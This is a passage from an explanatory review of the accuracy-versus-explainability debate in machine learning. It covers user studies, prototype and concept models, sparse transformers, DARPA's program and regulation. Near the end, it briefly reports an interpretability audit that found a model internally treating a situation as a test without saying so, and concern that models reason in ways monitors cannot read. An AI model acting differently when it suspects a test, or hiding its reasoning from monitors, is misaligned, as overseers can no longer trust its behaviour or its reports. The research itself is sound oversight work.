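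The preference for accuracy was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point. The slider may also have encouraged it, because hardly anyone would want a system that is "not at all accurate", however well it explains itself. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of mistakes may have made it seem more valuable. The juries' preference for explanation in criminal justice does not necessarily contradict the result, because none of the five decisions in the slider studies involved crime.

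Both projects built the trade-off into their questions, so neither is evidence that it exists. Van der Veer and colleagues say they assumed it, and cite a 2019 article by Gunning and others in support. They chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to reflect how real systems perform. The slider in effect turns the DARPA chart's slope into a survey question, since each step towards explainability lowers accuracy.

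The missing option, a model that is both accurate and explainable, matters most in criminal justice. Fifteen jurors were willing to accept below-expert accuracy in return for a full explanation. But on the Broward County records, a three-rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS and the black-box models that researchers tried, so a court might not have to give up accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues recognize that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, in which case there is no trade-off. The votes are a guide to what people would want where a gap in accuracy remains, as it may in reading medical scans.

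### Using a model and auditing it

Supporters of interpretable models can reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong people on the wrong task. An auditor may have weeks, knows how decision trees work, and wants to find out whether the model does anything dangerous, unlike a user such as a teacher who has ten minutes with an unfamiliar diagram. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) makes a related distinction between technical interpretability, where a model's internal logic is open to view, and a person's actual understanding of it, which can fall short even when the explanation is complete.

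The researchers who ran the experiments largely accept this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues write that a regulator investigating a refused loan, a data scientist fixing a model and a manager using one may need different things. Herm and colleagues warn against confusing the interpretability experts need to analyze a model with the explanations users need in their daily work.

The pneumonia model shows that people can predict a model's output without recognizing that it is wrong. A nurse who learned that the model gave asthmatic patients a low risk of dying could predict its output correctly every time. By Bell and colleagues' definition, the nurse would find the model highly explainable, and might then follow its advice and send those patients home. Doctors recognized the asthma pattern as an effect of intensive care, but to do so they needed to see what the model had learned and know why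 it was wrong.

Bell and colleagues argue that users can understand what a system does without understanding how it works, just as people use a television without knowing how it makes a picture. The comparison works only if faults are easy to see. A viewer notices a broken picture at once, but a school may not learn for a year that a model overlooked a student, and may never learn that the model did so for a bad reason.

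Auditing also matters when officials have a reason to call a model incomprehensible. Nussberger and colleagues describe a Covid-19 vaccination plan that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Anyone with access to the formula could find this out by reading it, without a user study.

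Still, the reply is a claim about experts, and it has limited experimental support. The task closest to an audit in these experiments was the apartment with three bathrooms, where participants did worse when they could see the formula. They were laypeople judging one apartment at a time, so the result may not apply to auditors, but it does show that access to a model's workings is not enough. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports a user study in which 25 participants, from novices to experts in machine learning and data analysis, answered questions about an additive model with pairwise terms. Those who claimed more expertise did not answer more accurately. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real benefit, and it tested quick questions about single predictions, but it does not support the idea that experts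 find such models easy.

A model's size also limits what an auditor can do. A forest of five very short trees might be quicker to audit than the hospital readmission model, an additive model with thousands of terms, although the additive model would sit further right on the chart and most of the chart's critics would also consider it more explainable.

A better experiment would give professional auditors a few days to find planted faults, such as blank incomes recorded as zeros, in several models. Some auditors would get a rule list, others an additive model, and others boosted trees with post-hoc explanations. Researchers could borrow from *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which has analysts judge cases with and without explanations and measures their accuracy, confidence and speed separately. The researchers could then tell whether an explanation had improved people's decisions or only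 made them more confident.

Which kind of understanding matters more depends on the chart's purpose. DARPA wanted to help users understand a system and trust it appropriately. Experiments with users are the relevant evidence by that standard, and they give little reason to rank techniques in a fixed order. Rudin is more concerned with whether anyone can find a model's flaws before it harms someone. A short rule list is clearly better for that than a forest of 500 trees, even if a hurried user finds the forest's display less confusing.

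## Images and language, where the gap has been largest

The case for readable models is strongest when every column of the data has a meaning. Photographs and sentences have no such columns. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers. If a bird in the photograph moves ten pixels to the left, most of those numbers change even though the bird is the same. A single word means more than a single pixel, but "not" or "bank" is of little use to a model without the words around it.

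*Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) points out that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, whereas the order of pixels and words matters. The paper adds that a question in a decision tree tests only one input at a time, which holds trees back on images and language. A generalized additive model would need a curve for each of the 150,528 numbers in the picture. Adding pairwise terms would mean checking about 11 billion pairs, and the model still could not represent a beak, which involves many neighboring pixels and can appear anywhere in the picture. Deep networks avoid these problems because they learn features such as edges and beaks from the data.

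### Hidden patterns and features nobody can write down

Crook and colleagues use this difference to argue against Rudin. They think some domains contain hidden patterns, which are complicated combinations of inputs that improve predictions but are hard to state simply. Rudin doubts that black boxes find useful patterns that a well-designed interpretable model could not also use. She suspects that many of these supposed patterns are accidental correlations in the training data.

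Crook and colleagues reply that, according to recent theory, large networks often do not overfit, meaning they do not mistake noise in the training data for real patterns. This only partly answers her, because a network that recognizes a hospital's portable x-ray machine can do well on new x-rays from the same hospital. It has not overfitted in the usual sense, but it is still relying on something irrelevant to the disease.

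Their historical argument is better. Before 2012, the best image classifiers relied on features engineers had designed, such as counts of edge directions in each small region. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a deep network called AlexNet failed to include the right label in its top five guesses for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best entry with designed features. Crook and colleagues infer from decades of disappointing results that simpler methods may be unable to learn the patterns these problems require. They make a similar argument about language models, which began to write coherent text as engineers increased the number of parameters.

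This history shows that learned features beat designed ones. It is weaker evidence that opaque models beat readable ones, because AlexNet's rivals were also opaque. They fed their designed features into classifiers with many thousands of inputs, too many for anyone to follow.

Crook and colleagues also describe "unengineerable features", which people use all the time but cannot write down for a computer. A birdwatcher knows what a hooked beak looks like, but a program needs a definition in pixels. Even if engineers could define some of these features, there may be far too many to write by hand. This is a good argument against building an image classifier from handwritten rules, but Rudin's answer could still be right if a model can learn its own features and use them in a way that people can follow.

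### Prototypes and concepts

Chen, Li and colleagues, a group that included Rudin, built a well-known model of this kind in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Their prototype network identifies 200 species of birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of the training photographs:

1. An ordinary image network, without its last layers, produces a 7-by-7 grid with 128 numbers in each of the 49 cells.
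2. The model stores ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all. Each one is also a list of 128 numbers and comes from one patch of a training photograph, such as a woodpecker's red crown.
3. The model measures the distance d between a prototype and each cell and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. It keeps the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. It multiplies each prototype's similarity by a weight, adds up the results for each species, and picks the species with the highest total.

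If three woodpecker prototypes have similarities of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, each with a weight of 1, they add 7.5 points to the woodpecker's total. A user can look at the three pairs of patches and check the sum.

The researchers built prototype versions of six standard networks and compared their accuracy with that of the unrestricted originals:

| Underlying network | Unrestricted | With prototypes |
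|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

Prototypes raised the accuracy of the two VGG networks, the oldest designs, and lowered that of the others by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Someone free to choose any network would lose about two points by using prototypes, since the best accuracy was 82.3% without them and 80.2% with them. Combining three prototype networks raised accuracy to nearly 85%, but a fair comparison would also combine three unrestricted networks.

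In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues instead required every prediction to pass through concepts that people had named. For the same 200 species, an image network first estimates 112 attributes, such as wing color and beak shape. Each species' score is a weighted sum of these estimates. If the model mistakes a black wing for a brown one, a user can correct that estimate and the model will recalculate the scores. The drawback is that people must first label the attributes in the training data.

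On the birds, the unrestricted network was right 82.5% of the time. The concept model was right 80.1% of the time when the researchers trained its two steps together, and 76.0% when they trained them separately. On knee x-rays, the concept model graded arthritis slightly more accurately than the unrestricted network, with a typical error of 0.42 grades compared with 0.44. Correcting two of its ten concepts, such as the narrowing of the joint, reduced the error to about 0.3.

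### Whether the prototypes and concepts mean what they appear to

The four-point difference between the two ways of training the bird model may partly reflect a change in what the concepts mean. When both steps train together, the network can adjust its estimate of "red wing" to help identify the species. An estimate of 0.62 instead of 0.58 could then carry information about the species that is unrelated to the wing's color.

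Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this kind of leakage with handwritten digits. They trained a network to estimate only whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, then removed all the 4s and 5s from the data. The two estimates should have been useless for the remaining digits, but a second model could use them to tell odd digits from even ones much better than chance. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found that concept estimates often depended on parts of the image unrelated to the concept.

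Prototypes have similar problems. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) made a prototype of a bird's head match another bird's stomach by adding noise too faint for people to notice. They also found that ordinary image compression could change the similarity scores. Two patches can therefore have similar values for the network's 128 numbers without looking alike to a person. Each cell of the grid also draws on a much larger area of the photograph than the patch the user sees.

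Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested prototype explanations on people and found that their judgments of similarity often differed from the model's. Participants also tended to find the explanations convincing even when the prediction was wrong, which is a serious weakness in a model meant to help people catch mistakes.

Later researchers made concept models easier to build. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) had a language model suggest the concepts and used a network trained on captioned images to score them, so nobody had to label attributes. Their model classified 72.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 76.1% for the unrestricted network. But in the same year, Yan, Wang and colleagues found that large sets of concepts suggested by a language model worked about as well as large sets of random words. When random words work about as well, a classifier's accuracy is not evidence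 that it relies on what the concepts mean.

Like the tabular foundation models with readable last steps, these models do most of their computation in an opaque network. They support Rudin to the extent that a readable last step lowers accuracy by only a few points, even on images. But Crook and colleagues thought the learned features were what simple models could not reproduce, and a reader of these models still has to take those features on trust.

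### A measured curve for language models

A more demanding approach is to make the inside of the network readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this with transformers, the networks behind today's language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has many connections, and many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons uses each neuron to represent several features.

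Gao and colleagues discouraged this by limiting each neuron to a few connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They trained the models on Python code and measured capability by pretraining loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. They then scored each model as follows:

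1. For one task, search for parts of the network that the task does not need, and freeze each of them at its average value.
2. Keep the smallest set of parts that still reaches a loss of 0.15 on the task, which is roughly 86% probability on the right answer. This set is the circuit for the task.
3. Count the connections within the circuit.
4. Repeat for the other tasks and take the geometric mean of the counts. Circuits with 10 and 1,000 connections have a geometric mean of 100, while their ordinary average is 505.

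At about the same pretraining loss, a sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than a dense model's. Among sparse models with the same total number of weights, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. This is the trade-off that the DARPA chart depicts, here with both quantities measured, although all the models were transformers.

Larger models had a better trade-off, with smaller circuits at the same loss. When the researchers increased the total number of weights but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, both loss and circuit size fell. They suggest this is because a larger network has more places to put the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron. Training on more data also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

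### What the circuits explain and what they cost

The circuit for closing quotation marks has just nine connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head, which copies information from one position to another, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's signal, and the model produces a closing mark of the same kind.

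Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close it with too few brackets. When they tested this, the model made the mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Studying the circuit revealed a fault that a user might never have come across, and auditors need this kind of understanding.

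However, Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those circuits looked simple, and each took about a day. In a model with ten million nonzero weights, a circuit of nine connections would account for less than a millionth of them. Some parts of the circuits also do jobs outside the task. The researchers acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for human understanding, and that complex behavior in a larger model might have no simple description.

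The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better software could reduce this, but graphics processors work best on dense blocks of numbers, and Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They have also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that is far behind today's best.

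One alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. In an early test, researchers changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which then became much more likely to produce the other type. Developers can keep the efficient dense model this way, but the sparse one becomes a post-hoc explanation that may not match it.

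A successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which can inflate the total. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9% of the weights count as interpretable before anyone has explained anything, so the fraction of nonzero weights that are interpretable is more useful.

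Other language models built for readability have carried a much smaller penalty but leave more unexplained. In *Backpack Language Models* (2023), Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues gave each word several "sense" vectors, lists of numbers that often capture different aspects of its meaning. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the senses of the words so far. It needed 170 million parameters to match the loss of an ordinary model with 124 million, or 37% more. Anyone can inspect the senses and the sum, but an ordinary transformer computes the weights, and that step remains unexplained.

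### Whether ordinary networks are already readable

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that neurons in ordinary networks are easy to understand. If he is right, there may be no need to give up performance for sparsity. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked on some of the early studies that convinced the field of superposition. He now thinks that he and others misread the evidence, and that weak tools and flaws in the design of early networks explain most of the apparent confusion.

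Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image network whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. He retrained it with standard design improvements, without changing its size or training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced these improvements to help deep layers learn better, so the same changes that helped performance also made the network more explainable, which is the opposite of what the DARPA chart's slope suggests.

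In language models, Cammarata studied the positive and negative halves of each neuron's activity separately. From early checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. In a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, only 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Better methods or looser standards may account for some of the change.

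A plausible description does not establish that a neuron is readable. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion to Cammarata's paper, takes a sensible step towards this by including comparisons with random directions in the network's activity.

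*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports part of Cammarata's view. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model does the same job in two seemingly unrelated contexts, promoting the name "John" for both the author of a Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of these neurons represented related concepts.

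Even if every neuron is clear, a prediction may involve too many of them for anyone to follow. Tigges and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 active neurons in a layer for each token raised one model's loss by 2.9%. In a network with 40 such layers, that would still be 12,800 neurons for a single token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

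A random forest has the same problem, because people can read each tree but not the whole forest. Cammarata's evidence, if it holds up, would help an auditor see what a network has learned, such as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. It does not yet make whole predictions easy to trace, and by inneratom-ai's measure, tracing them gets harder as models grow.

### From complete accounts to partial ones

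Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by dividing them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced a shift towards research that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and translating its internal activity into text was proving easier. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

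These decisions are evidence that full explanation is hard, but not that it is impossible. Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change, including the need to investigate recent misbehavior by AI systems and the concern that developers may become less able to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This ability improves performance but makes one kind of explanation less informative, although Lindsey does not suggest that better performance must always have this effect.

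*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the new translation methods, developed at Anthropic. One copy of a language model turns a list of internal activations into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve useful information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented a situation as a test but never mentioned one in its output. Other methods supported these findings.

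Like other post-hoc explanations, the translation does not reduce the model's performance, but its training does not directly reward true or even readable descriptions. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

For images and language, explainability currently means lower accuracy or more computation, and how much depends on what people need to understand. A bird classifier with a readable last step loses about two points of accuracy, and an ImageNet classifier with one loses about four. A language model with small circuits for simple tasks needs at least 100 times as much computation as an ordinary one. No one has yet traced a leading language model's computation from beginning to end, so the size of the trade-off for that kind of explainability is still unknown.

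## How far the chart steered research and policy

Readable models have lagged furthest in performance on images, video and text, and most of DARPA's research teams worked on these kinds of data. The explainable AI program funded 11 teams to build systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. According to Gunning and Aha, five of the 11 worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems such as drones, and three on both.

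### What the 11 teams built

The table sorts the teams by whether they mainly built interpretable models or mainly explained models that people could not read.

| Team | Main approach | Some of its test problems |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA | Interpretable models | Scenes from video cameras, household robots |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Interpretable models | Human activities in video and text |
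| Carnegie Mellon | Both | Atari games, simulated driving |
| PARC | Both | Simulated drone flights |
| UC Berkeley | Explaining deep networks | Driving, questions about images |
| Charles River Analytics | Explaining black boxes | Spotting pedestrians, Atari games |
| Oregon State | Explaining deep networks | Strategy games |
| SRI International | Explaining deep networks | Questions about images and films |
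| Raytheon BBN | Explaining deep networks | Questions about images and video |
| Texas A&M | Explaining deep networks | Social media, news, photographs |
| Rutgers | Explaining black boxes | Images, text, events in films |

By this count, two teams mainly pursued interpretable models, seven explained black boxes and two did both. The sorting takes some judgment. Berkeley, for example, also built networks with a structure people could follow, so it could count as doing both.

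Both teams at the top used neural networks. UCLA's system described a scene as a structure of parts and causes, but built that structure on features a deep network had found in the video. The Dallas team combined neural networks and support vector machines with a family of probabilistic models that includes decision trees.

Texas A&M's approach was close to what Rudin criticizes. A deep model made the predictions, and a shallow model trained to mimic it supplied the explanations. The team could have measured how much accuracy the deep model added by also making the predictions with the shallow one.

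None of the listed problems resembles the loan files, court records and patient charts in Rudin's examples. Carnegie Mellon's list includes the electrical grid, which Rudin had also worked on, but that team was studying autonomous systems that learn by trial and error. The program therefore produced almost no evidence about her main claim.

Blaming the chart for this would be a mistake, because DARPA chose its test problems for military reasons. It wanted to help intelligence analysts search huge collections of images and video, and to help operators decide when to rely on an autonomous vehicle. Anyone starting from those problems in 2016 would probably have funded a lot of work on deep networks, whatever they believed about decision trees. Gunning and Aha also list only the winning teams, so it is unclear whether DARPA turned down many proposals for interpretable models or received few.

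*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, an account by participants in the program, describes the program's fundamental goal as opening the black box without sacrificing performance. This description omits the program's other approach, which was to make readable techniques more accurate. The participants also found that many game-playing agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle, so the chart's placement of techniques by performance may be as doubtful as its placement of them by explainability.

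DARPA had planned to test the teams on the same problems, but its managers decided they would learn more from a wide range of problems. This was sensible for exploring different kinds of explanation, but it meant that nobody compared the 11 approaches side by side. In 2021 the managers reported some evidence that explainability can improve performance, because training a system to explain itself gives it extra guidance. They did not expect this in every case.

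### How surveys restated the trade-off

Survey articles brought the trade-off to readers outside DARPA. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) review about 400 publications. They accept the objection that complex models are not necessarily more accurate, particularly when the data are well structured and the inputs are good. They still expect a trade-off when the pattern to be learned is complicated and the data cover a wide range of cases and are plentiful enough to train a complex model.

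This position is reasonable and more careful than either DARPA's sentence about an inherent tension or Rudin's remark that she had never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. But they then draw what they call a "tentative" trade-off curve, inspired by Gunning's work, with an area above it that explainable AI might reach. The conditions are in the text, so a reader who sees only the figure will take away a general rule, much as readers of the DARPA chart did.

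The figure also fits poorly with the survey's definitions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define interpretability as a passive property of a model, the degree to which it makes sense to a person, and explainability as an active one, which covers steps taken to clarify the model. A post-hoc explanation is one such step, but it leaves the model unchanged, so by these definitions it cannot raise a curve that plots performance against interpretability. Elsewhere, they use "trade-off between interpretability and accuracy" for a different choice, between a simple description of how a system works and an exhaustive one.

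Derks and de Waal (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, restate the claim with a hedge, writing that higher accuracy "usually, but not necessarily" means lower explainability. They use DARPA's own example of decision trees and deep learning. They also reverse the program's goal, describing an effort to develop more accurate models that kept a high level of explainability, whereas DARPA wanted more explainable models that kept a high level of performance.

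In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Saeed and Omlin (2021) sorted the open problems raised in 58 papers, nearly all of them reviews. Only five papers raised the trade-off between interpretability and performance, while 23 called for clearer definitions and measures. This suggests that the trade-off was not a major topic of debate, but it does not show that few reviewers believed in it, because people rarely list something as an open problem if they take it for granted. Rudin wrote in 2019 that every recent review she knew of implied that the trade-off generally occurs.

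Saeed and Omlin's discussion of the trade-off mostly follows Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, raising the same objection and then the same conditions. They also ask who decides how much accuracy to give up, a useful question they take from another paper. They think developers should discuss this with the model's intended users.

Later work did not always repeat Gunning's warning that the chart was notional, a word he had put on its explainability axis in 2016. *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), includes a figure captioned "Trade-off Between Model Interpretability and Learning Performance". The caption uses DARPA's term for the vertical axis, "learning performance", but does not include "notional" or "tentative". Yet in their advice to regulators, the researchers write that interpretability and accuracy are not necessarily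 in conflict over the whole process of building a model, which is Rudin's argument about iteration.

They also ask readers to imagine a diagnostic tool with a 2% error rate that gives no explanations, and a doctor with a 15% error rate who can explain every decision. They write that most people would hesitate to trust the tool. They give no data for this, and most jurors in the Manchester and Coventry citizens' juries preferred accuracy to explanations for diagnosing strokes.

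All four papers include Rudin's objection or a similar hedge, and none drops the trade-off as a result, though four papers are a small and unsystematic sample. Her criticism seems to have entered this literature as a qualification. It had more effect on benchmark studies, such as the one by Kruschel and colleagues, which set out to measure the gap on tabular data.

### Whether researchers stopped trying

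Rudin goes further, writing that this belief has led many researchers "to forgo the *attempt* to produce an interpretable model". She gives no data or citation for this claim, and it is hard to test because there is no record of models that nobody tried to build. She also writes that standard software offers little help with interpretable methods.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues counted publications in the Scopus database in December 2019 and found that interest in techniques for explaining AI models spread through the research community only from 2017, the year DARPA's teams started work. The program may have drawn researchers to the topic, but the timing is also consistent with several other causes.

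One kind of research can also grow without another declining. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers on interpretable models and 50 on post-hoc explanation in one year, and 150 and 500 a few years later. The share of papers on interpretable models falls from 67% to 23%, even though their number rises by half. These papers are also hard to count. Rudin points out that they often have neither "interpretable" nor "explainable" in the title, so a keyword search would miss many of them.

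Evidence from practice is mixed. Christodoulou and colleagues' review of clinical prediction found 71 studies that tested logistic regression alongside machine learning, so many medical researchers did try a simple model. But the review included only studies that made this comparison, so it cannot show how many others skipped it. FICO's credit contest may be an example of what Rudin describes, if she is right that the company told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards.

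Banks and insurers seem not to have given up on interpretable models. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, describes their practice in *Task 3*, part of its guidance on explaining AI decisions. It reports that some firms in these industries increasingly train opaque "challenger" models, but use them to choose inputs and to check how well their main model is doing. They continue to select interpretable models for decisions about customers. This evidence concerns what firms deploy under close regulation, so we can infer little from it about what academics choose to study.

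Believing in a trade-off can also motivate work on interpretable models. Caruana and colleagues accepted that accuracy and intelligibility often conflict, and built a more accurate additive model to reduce the conflict. DARPA believed the tension was inherent and funded at least two teams to work on interpretable models. The belief is most likely to discourage people who think the gap is too large to close or who assume someone else has already checked.

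In her paper, Rudin gives other reasons why people choose black boxes. Companies can charge for the predictions of a secret model, while a three-rule list would be hard to sell. Interpretable models also take more work to build, whereas many explanation methods need only derivatives, which standard software calculates easily. These incentives would exist even if everybody agreed that the two kinds of model were equally accurate. Her claim is plausible for some researchers, but there is no good estimate of how many.

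### How much was due to the chart

Even if belief in the trade-off did discourage research, the chart was only one source of that belief, which Breiman and a popular textbook had both expressed earlier. LIME, the post-hoc method by Ribeiro and colleagues, was already available when DARPA invited proposals. Deep networks had been winning image-recognition contests since 2012, and people would have wanted explanations of them without DARPA's encouragement.

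The program's funding and vocabulary probably had more influence than the chart's slope. Gunning and Aha write that DARPA chose the name "explainable AI" over "interpretable" or "transparent" AI because it wanted to make systems understandable through effective explanations. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues start from Gunning's definition of the field and revise it. Researchers who enter a field called explainable AI may well think first of explaining existing models, even if they have never seen the chart.

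Of the individual studies, the chart most clearly influenced the citizens' juries, whose designers cited Gunning when they built a trade-off into the jurors' options.

### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin thinks that research alone will not solve the problem, because the companies that profit from black boxes do not suffer the consequences of the models' mistakes. If a typing error in a risk score keeps someone in prison for years, the company that sold the score loses nothing. She also cites the California wildfires of 2018, when BreezoMeter's proprietary model, which Google used, rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities. Other models showed dangerous pollution, and people were finding ash on their cars. She notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable result.

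She first proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. She suggests that selling a black box then could count as false advertising. To replace the lost licensing income, a developer could receive a lump sum for an interpretable model and release it to the public. She acknowledges that if governments applied the rule too broadly, companies might stay away from areas where machine learning could help.

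The second proposal is less strict. Organizations could still introduce a black box, but they would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. Judges, patients or customers could then see how much accuracy, if any, they gained in return for the loss of transparency.

Two of the five invented loan models from the start of the discussion show how the proposals would differ. Model E has 6,000 rules and is 85% accurate, while model B has nine rules and is 84% accurate. Under the first proposal, the bank could use E if "the same level of performance" means exactly the same accuracy, but not if the regulator allows a difference of one point. Under the second, the bank could use E either way, as long as it reported B's 84%.

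Both rules depend on how hard someone looks for a good interpretable model. A bank that wanted to keep E could try only model A, which has four rules and an accuracy of 78%, and report a gap of seven percentage points. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but critics need the data to prove that a better model exists. Outsiders could compare COMPAS with a three-rule list only because ProPublica had published the Broward County records, and lenders and hospitals seldom publish theirs.

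A regulator would also have to choose a metric and decide what counts as interpretable. IBM's six-question model from the FICO contest came close to the best black box on accuracy but not on AUC, so it might pass one test and clearly fail the other. Rudin's broad definition of interpretability would give companies more room to argue that their model already qualifies.

The second proposal looks more workable because it does not require proof that no good interpretable model exists, and even an imperfect report would give critics a number to challenge.

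### What regulators ask for

European law gives people some rights to an explanation but leaves the choice of model largely to the developer. In 2019 Rudin complained that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, called only for an explanation, and that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Surveys have disagreed about whether the GDPR creates a right to an explanation. Saeed and Omlin write that it does, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call the right "not-yet available".

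The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and policing. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role. Neither article bans the use of a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

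The Act comes closest to Rudin's second proposal in requiring developers to record, in their technical documentation, any trade-offs they made to meet its requirements. That record is for the authorities, and developers need not include the accuracy of an interpretable alternative. Ramachandram and colleagues add that regulations in general rarely define a sufficient explanation or specify how to test one.

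In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this duty to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which said that lenders could not use an algorithm that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not end the duty to give reasons, which comes from the statute.

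A later circular told lenders that they could not rely on the CFPB's standard checklist of reasons if those reasons did not match the real ones. The National Consumer Law Center's library has no withdrawal notice on its page for this circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024). Neither circular limited lenders to interpretable models. A lender using boosted trees could comply by finding the reasons with a post-hoc method, provided that they were accurate, but Rudin doubts that they would be.

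The UK guidance comes closest to her position. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute published it on May 20, 2020, according to a summary by Prinsley, Randall and Yaros (2020). The ICO advises organizations to use interpretable techniques where possible and appropriate. For data about people's social circumstances or behavior, it tells them to prioritize interpretable models and avoid black boxes. It is more permissive about biological and physical data, and accepts that opaque models are likely to be the most effective for classifying images or recognizing speech.

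The ICO advises an organization that still wants a black box to first consider the risks, check that it has the skills to manage them, find suitable tools for explaining the model, and record how it made the choice. It also suggests measuring the performance and interpretability of the organization's existing system as a baseline. This resembles Rudin's second proposal, but the existing system may be a poor example of what an interpretable model can do, and the organization does not have to publish the result.

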